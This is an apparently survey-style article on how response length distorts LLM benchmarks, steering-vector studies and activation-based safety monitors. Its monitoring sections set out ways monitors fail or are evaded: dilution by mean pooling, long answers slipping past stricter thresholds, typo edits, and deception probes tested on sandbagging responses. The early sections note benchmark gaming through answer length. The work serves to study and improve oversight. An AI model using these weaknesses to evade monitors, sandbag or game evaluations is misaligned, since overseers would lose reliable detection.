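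The adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement was suggestive (p = 0.07). A developer could cheat by shortening a model's answers to questions it handled badly, because the regression would attribute the poor results to length and remove the penalty. To guard against this, Dubois and colleagues shrank *φ* slightly towards zero.

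*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) later questioned whether the data could support such an estimate, because AlpacaEval never checks whether a model's answer lengths overlap with the baseline's. If a model's answers are always longer, the data can't show how good they would be at equal length. The paper identified this as a possible problem for one of its own models, which wrote 1,883 more characters per answer than the model it started from and had a surprisingly high adjusted win rate. It suggested prompting such models for shorter or longer answers.

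*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the requested length and found that one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Developers can therefore still influence the score through length instructions. This doesn't show that the regression is wrong, since an instruction to write less may also make a model omit something useful, which a good judge should penalise.

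Other papers replaced or simplified the regression. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) matched the length of the reference answer to that of the answer being tested, which assumes that reference answers of different lengths are equally good. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) used a common-slope model to regress judges' scores on the generation method, the model and length. It set length to zero, which is harmless only because the slope is common.

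*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used the Arena-Hard benchmark's built-in length control to evaluate a new training method. The adjustment lowered the method's score on hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30. Training on quality alone had an adjusted score of 16.60. The choice of length adjustment can change a conclusion. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) used several judges to test 15 expected rankings between pairs of models. For one pair, the judges' disagreement disappeared under one of two length adjustments but not the other.

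### Steering verbosity in compressed models

Bhandari and Wade treated length as the outcome. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both at full 16-bit precision and with weights quantised to 8 or 4 bits. They built steering vectors from verbose and terse answers to the same prompts, then measured the median number of generated tokens at each steering strength.

Bhandari and Wade left failed responses out of the median. A response failed if it reached the 2,048-token limit without finishing or became highly repetitive. They reported the failure rate separately because the failed responses were not missing at random. Steering towards verbosity caused more failures, and the failed responses could be unusually long.

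Excluding responses that reach the token limit can understate how much steering increases length. In an invented example, five unsteered responses have 300, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 tokens, with a median of 900. Steering would double every length, but a 2,048-token limit cuts off the last two responses, which would have had 2,400 and 3,000 tokens. Excluding them leaves a median of 1,200, an apparent increase of only a third. Counting them as 2,048 tokens gives the correct median of 1,800, because both are still above the median. This works if fewer than half the responses reach the limit and those that do would otherwise have finished normally, so it makes less sense for a response stuck in a loop.

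Steering lengthened responses gradually. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median rose from 203 to 258 tokens before higher strengths led to runaway text and then complete failure. Shortening was much more limited. Responses became at most 12% to 30% shorter, and stronger steering made the models stop immediately with empty output. Quantisation hardly changed this pattern. Each strength was tested on only about ten prompts in each of five runs, so the percentages are rough.

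The collapse also distorted the accuracy comparison. Bhandari and Wade planned to compare models at strengths that produced a fixed share of the largest effect on length, but that effect was often the drop to zero tokens, so the chosen strength fell at the edge of the collapse. Accuracy fell by an average of 8 percentage points where nearby failure rates were below 5%, and by 53 where they were at least 30%. They corrected for this by ignoring strengths with more than 10% failures when setting the target effect. On the shortening side, no model reached even the smallest target effect before collapsing, so they did not measure accuracy there, and the study does not show how mild shortening affects it.

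### Making reasoning shorter

In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025), Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram built a steering vector from last-token activations on 50 pairs of verbose and concise solutions. It shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning on school mathematics by 67% and raised accuracy by 0.2%. On the harder MATH-500 set, it shortened the reasoning of the 32-billion-parameter QwQ by 51% and raised accuracy by 0.4%.

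The tested models wrote the verbose solutions themselves, while GPT-4o wrote the concise ones with as little English as possible. The vector may therefore reflect differences in author and in the use of prose or formulas, as well as length. This weakens the claim that the vector represents verbosity, though the savings are just as useful.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, reduced a different source of contamination, which was position in the solution. To build a difference-of-means vector for Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko chose two points at similar depth in each of 297 correct solutions, one just before a paragraph beginning with "Wait" and the other just before an ordinary paragraph. This largely removed the gap in position, but the points could still differ in how far the solution had progressed. In a similar comparison, 62% of automatically generated descriptions of activations before "Wait" mentioned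 an "answer", compared with 23% before an ordinary paragraph, so the vector may partly reflect having reached an answer.

Vitenko also built a vector by editing such descriptions. One model turned an activation into text, and another turned text back into an activation. At 35 points where the reasoning model was about to express doubt, Vitenko replaced the predicted doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue, and averaged the resulting changes in activation. The table compares both vectors with a prompt asking for concise solutions and with random vectors. The reasoning model had solved each of the school problems in all four earlier attempts.

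| Method | School problems: tokens saved | Accuracy change, points | MATH-500: tokens saved | Accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited descriptions | 42.9% | −0.78 | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Difference of means | 26.8% | −0.30 | 20.1% | −1.45 |
| Concision prompt | 37.0% | −0.55 | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| Random vectors | −18.9% to 0.0% | −0.2 to +0.1 | −7.6% to −5.2% | 0.00 to +0.35 |

Random vectors did not shorten the reasoning, so the reduction in length did not come just from disturbing the model. But the prompt did nearly as well as the best vector on school problems. On 322 other school problems, which were harder for the model, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while steering with the edited-description vector left it about the same.

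That vector reduced accuracy more on harder problems. On MATH-500, accuracy did not change for the easiest problems but fell by 8.2 points for the hardest. On 128 competition problems, it fell by 7.0 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 3.2 to 5.6 points for three larger ones, with token savings of only 11% to 23%. Steering may have removed checks that were catching errors, although Vitenko's tests do not separate this from other damage. In a related experiment, stopping the model as soon as its answer had settled lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting it continue, so some of the later text was useful.

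Token counts can also mislead when steering changes the language a model writes in. With steering at full strength, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at the competition problems. The same reasoning may take a different number of tokens in Chinese, and Vitenko used only English phrases to count doubtful paragraphs.

### What to call the direction

Success at changing length does not show that a vector is the model's length direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot determine a unique vector. For a small steering strength *α*,

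change in output scores ≈ *α* × *J* × steering vector

where *J* is a matrix describing how the scores for possible next tokens respond to small changes in the activation. If *J* × *w* = 0 for some vector *w*, adding any multiple of *w* to the steering vector leaves the output unchanged under this approximation. Infinitely many vectors would then have the same effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in two models. Adding random perpendicular vectors changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. For sentiment in Llama, two methods of building the vector gave directions about 123 degrees apart, but the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

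The experimental evidence is weaker than the algebraic argument. A random direction among thousands will probably have little effect on any one trait, and two vectors can also score similarly because neither has much effect. An exact *w* is not guaranteed to exist either, since *J* has far more rows than columns and varies with the prompt. Still, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also found that vectors from seven kinds of prompt pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall.

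Researchers need to measure the length of steered responses directly, because the angle between a steering vector and an estimated length direction does not predict how much the vector changes output length. A component along that direction may have no effect on the output, and a vector perpendicular to it may still make responses longer.

Two vectors can also have similar effects on one behaviour and different effects on another. In a separate test, Vitenko's two vectors each removed about 90% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, but one reduced the median reasoning length by 55% and the other by 27%, so calling both "the doubt direction" would hide their different effects on length.

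Clean separation between the two sets of examples doesn't prove that a steering vector represents the concept it is named after. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found that vectors steered better when the sets were further apart relative to their internal spread. In artificial data with a known true direction, this separation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched that direction. But only the true feature differed systematically between the artificial sets. If the sets also differed in length, that difference would increase their separation while shifting the vector away from the concept's direction.

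## Length in activation monitoring

An activation monitor is used to decide, for example, whether to stop a response or send it for review. A probe scores each token, a pooling rule combines the scores, and the monitor raises an alarm if the result crosses a threshold. Many monitors do this while the model is still generating the response. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) raises an alarm at the first step whose safety score falls below a fixed threshold, so the decision depends on the lowest score so far. Output length affects both false alarms on benign responses and misses on harmful ones.

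Whether a monitor should respond to length depends on its purpose. If harmful responses in deployment are longer, length is useful evidence, and an operator who only wants to catch them has no reason to remove it. But researchers who claim that the monitor detects a particular internal state, such as an intention to deceive, need to control for length, because a monitor that tracks only length could catch the same responses.

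Length is also useful to a monitor only if it is known early enough to act on. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied responses that fall into a repetitive loop and run until they reach a 4,096-token limit. A rule that checked only whether a response had reached the limit had an almost perfect AUROC, but by then the response had already ended. Linear probes typically raised their first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the loop started in two of the three models, but in the third it usually came after the loop had started.

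### When one high score raises an alarm

Suppose a monitor uses the highest token score, and let *q* be the probability that a benign token scores above the threshold. A benign response of *n* tokens avoids an alarm only if every token stays below it. If the tokens are independent, this has probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With a per-token rate of *q* = 0.0001, the per-document rate is about 1% at 100 tokens and 18% at 2,000. Keeping it at 1% for 2,000 tokens would require *q* to be about 0.000005. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) makes a similar calculation for texts of about 120 tokens, where a 1% rate per document requires a rate near 0.0001 per token.

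Tokens in the same response are not independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that, for any correlation between them, the false alarm rate lies between *q* and *nq*. For 2,000 tokens and an average *q* of 0.0001, the range is 0.01% to 20%. The table shows three possibilities with the same average *q*.

| Where benign tokens cross the threshold | 100 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
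|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.0% | 18% | 63% |
| In runs of five neighbouring tokens | 0.2% | 4% | 18% |
| Only in 1% of responses, independently within them | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Runs leave fewer separate chances of a false alarm, but the false-alarm rate still rises steadily with length. In the last row, the false alarms all come from a small group of responses, perhaps those about computer viruses. Almost every response in that group raises an alarm within a few hundred tokens, and extra length after that makes no difference.

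Results in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) suggest that topic can affect a monitor's flag rate more than length does. The paper describes a cyber-misuse monitor with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions. At that threshold, the monitor flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, but 5.73% of 750 isolated benign requests about cybersecurity.

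Length can also make a useless monitor look good. If a monitor scores each response by its highest token score, and the token scores are pure noise, the longer of two responses is more likely to score higher. With harmful responses of 400 tokens and benign ones of 100, the AUROC is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.80.

De Negri and colleagues compared their probes with random alarms, which flag every token with the same small probability. Suppose healthy responses have 500 tokens and failing ones have 4,096. If random alarms flag 5% of the healthy responses, they will flag about 34% of the failing ones just because those are longer.

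### What averaging misses

Mean pooling tends to miss short harmful passages in long responses. Suppose harmful tokens score 0.9, other tokens score 0.1 and the threshold is 0.3. A 100-token response with a 50-token harmful passage has a mean of 0.5 and is flagged, but a 2,000-token response with the same passage has a mean of 0.12 and is not.

False alarms from mean pooling are often more common in short responses, because their averages are noisier. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derived the size of this effect for detectors of AI-written text, some of which average a score over tokens much as a mean-pooled probe does. If the average benign score is the same at every length, a threshold set at *n*₀ tokens has a false alarm rate at *n* tokens of

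1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n*/*n*₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is 2.33 for a 1% rate at *n*₀. A threshold with a 1% rate at 200 tokens therefore has a rate of 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50. Correlation between tokens doesn't change this result if it reduces the effective number of tokens by the same proportion at every length.

The result changes if the average benign score varies with length. Janga and Zhan set thresholds on 200-token passages for a 5% false alarm rate, then applied them to 10-token passages. The Binoculars detector wrongly flagged 29.4% of the human-written passages. A detector based on log-likelihood flagged only 1.0%, because it gave short human passages lower scores on average.

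### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study of cyberattack probes, provides the clearest evidence on pooling and length. The probes read prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the study concerns prompt length rather than output length, but pooling raises the same problem for both. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones took much more compute, and chose the thresholds without long prompts. They then tested the probes on long prompts that combined a request with code from public repositories. The benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

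They compared mean pooling with several other designs:

- **Attention** takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations.
- **MultiMax** has several scoring heads, takes each head's highest token score and adds them up.
- **Maximum of rolling means** takes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and keeps the highest.

The table shows the error rates for ordinary benign prompts and for attacks.

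| Probe | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Misses, short | Misses, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

The mean and attention probes almost never raised an alarm on long prompts, whether benign or harmful. The paper describes the attention probe as prone to false alarms on long prompts, but in these figures it misses attacks instead. MultiMax caught nearly every long attack but raised more false alarms, and a version with 20 heads wrongly flagged 82% of benign long prompts. Rolling means did well on both benign and harmful long prompts because the rest of the prompt cannot dilute a ten-token window and one unusual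 token has less influence on it. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

These results don't separate the effect of pooling from that of the threshold. A lower threshold for long prompts might have let the mean-pooled probe catch more attacks, although a 500-token request makes up less than 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt. The short attacks were all under 10,000 tokens, so the table doesn't show where between these lengths each design begins to fail.

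*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addresses false alarms caused by a few technical terms in harmless conversations. During training, the researchers averaged the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows so that a single term could not decide the result. On biology conversations, this improved detection at a 1% false alarm rate by 35.55% over strong streaming baselines. The gains were much smaller on a general set of high-stakes conversations. These conversations were shorter (about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000), but their definition of harm was also looser, so length may not explain the smaller gains.

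### Which tokens a deception probe averages

The choice of tokens can change the direction of a result as well as its size. In a 2026 experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two probes were trained on role-playing dialogues to detect deception. One used the average activation over the whole response, and the other used the average over its last four tokens. Both were tested on 912 honest and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) responses, first in their original form and then as a single sentence that gave only the chosen answer.

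| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, one-sentence versions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

Shortening the responses raised the AUROC under one pooling rule and lowered it under the other. On the original responses, the whole-response probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagging ones, while the four-token probe did slightly better than chance. Cutting the responses to one sentence also removed their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether length alone caused the changes.

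*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) seems to contradict this. Across 2,000 deception probes, the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variance in performance, while the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in training explained 70.6%. But the 0.6% is an average effect, which can be small even if a pooling rule helps with one response format and hurts with another. The Llama experiment found this kind of dependence on format.

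No pooling rule is best for every task. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), where no text exceeded 512 tokens, the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which tested hallucination detectors on answers of about 740 tokens, methods that combined many positions did better than probes at a fixed position. Length alone was a weak predictor there, with an AUROC of at most 0.59.

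### Thresholds for different lengths

A common way to set a threshold is to record the highest score in each benign response and choose a value that only 1% of these maxima exceed. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a version of this method that is guaranteed to control the overall false alarm rate, even when steps are correlated, as long as the mix of lengths stays the same. But the rate can differ greatly between lengths. If half of benign responses have 100 tokens, half have 2,000, and token scores are independent, an overall rate of 1% means about 0.1% for the short responses and 1.9% for the long ones.

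Calibrating a separate threshold for each length makes false alarm rates more even across lengths. Choi, Kim and Dubrawski (2026), in *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control*, did this for windows of time-series data after finding that a single calibration gave different rates at different lengths. Janga and Zhan's separate thresholds produced average rates between 4.9% and 5.0% for every detector and length, against a target of 5%. With a single threshold for lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, the Binoculars detector had a rate of 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

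Using narrow length bands requires a lot of benign data. Gao calculates that researchers need at least 59 independent benign cases to be 95% confident that a threshold's false alarm rate is at most 5%. The same formula gives 299 cases for a 1% rate, so five length bands would require about 1,500. Repeated responses to the same question don't count as independent cases. With the minimum number of cases, the threshold is the highest benign score observed, so the monitor may miss many of the cases it should flag.

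When a monitor runs during generation, the final length is unknown, so the threshold has to depend on the number of tokens so far. *gridcp* (2026), a software library for detecting changes in data streams, calibrates a threshold for a stated stream length and guarantees the false alarm rate only for that length. In a simulation, adding a time-dependent penalty kept the rate close to its target on much longer streams. A simple alternative is to choose a smaller *q* for each successive token so that the values sum to at most 1%. The false alarm rate is then at most 1% at every length, whatever the correlation. But the threshold keeps rising, so the monitor is more likely to miss harm that begins late.

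If a monitor uses stricter thresholds for long responses, users seeking harmful help could also evade it by asking for a long answer. If token scores are independent and normally distributed, keeping false alarms at 1% requires a threshold 3.7 standard deviations above the benign mean for 100 tokens and 4.4 for 2,000. A harmful token that scores 4.5 standard deviations above that mean on average would cross the lower threshold 78% of the time and the higher one 53% of the time.

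### Evaluating a monitor at different lengths

An evaluation should report false alarms, misses, and the number of benign and harmful responses in each length band. An overall AUROC can hide failures at the threshold in use. Gao describes a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate. The counts matter because long responses are often scarce. Alfano and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as the preceding text grew longer, but only 29 of their 2,145 test sessions reached 128,000 tokens.

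A length-only baseline is as useful here as in probing studies, and researchers should also test the monitor with length as an added input. If adding length reduces errors on realistic traffic, an operator may reasonably include it. For a monitor that runs during generation, the length input should be the number of tokens generated so far, because the final length is not yet known.

Another useful test is to change verbosity while keeping the monitored property the same. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) ran a similar test by adding typing errors to prompts. A language-model judge confirmed that 94.6% of the edited prompts kept their original intent. At a 1% false alarm rate, a probe that used only the last token of the user's message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts before the edits and 85.4% after them. Adjusting the threshold could not restore the original performance.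 A probe that averaged the last 16 tokens lost less than one percentage point.

Researchers could request the same benign answer in 100 and 500 tokens and compare the false alarm rates, then do the same with harmful answers. Keeping harmfulness constant is more difficult with length than with typing errors, because a longer harmful answer may contain more usable detail, which would make it more harmful.

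### When responses become longer after deployment

Length-specific thresholds can fail if a model update or a new system prompt changes how much the model writes. In an invented example, a monitor averages token scores. Benign responses over 500 tokens are mostly code and average 0.20, while shorter ones are mostly medical advice and average 0.30. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group, thresholds of 0.32 for long responses and 0.42 for short ones each produce a 1% false alarm rate.

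An update then lengthens the medical answers to more than 500 tokens without changing their scores. The monitor now compares them with the threshold for code, and 37% of them raise an alarm. If the two kinds of response are equally common, a single threshold of 0.40 would have given an overall false alarm rate of 1% both before and after the update.

A single threshold does worse than separate thresholds for each length when length affects scores through the way they are calculated. For example, if a monitor uses the highest of many independent token scores and has a 1% false alarm rate at 400 tokens, the rate rises to about 2% at 800 tokens. Separate thresholds would prevent this increase. The better choice therefore depends on why scores vary with length. Content can also change the false alarm rate a lot, even at a fixed length. At 50 tokens, one of Janga and Zhan's thresholds wrongly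 flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of news passages.

Before an update, operators can measure its total effect on alarms by running a fixed set of benign questions through the old and new versions and comparing the alarm counts. After release, a shift in the share of responses in each length band is a reason to recalibrate.

The harm from extra alarms also depends on how the system responds to them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an alarm from the first classifier sends the conversation to a more accurate one instead of triggering a refusal, so more false alarms are acceptable at the first stage. But longer responses take more computation to recheck. If an update doubles both the alarm rate and the length of the flagged text, the second classifier has to process four times as much text.
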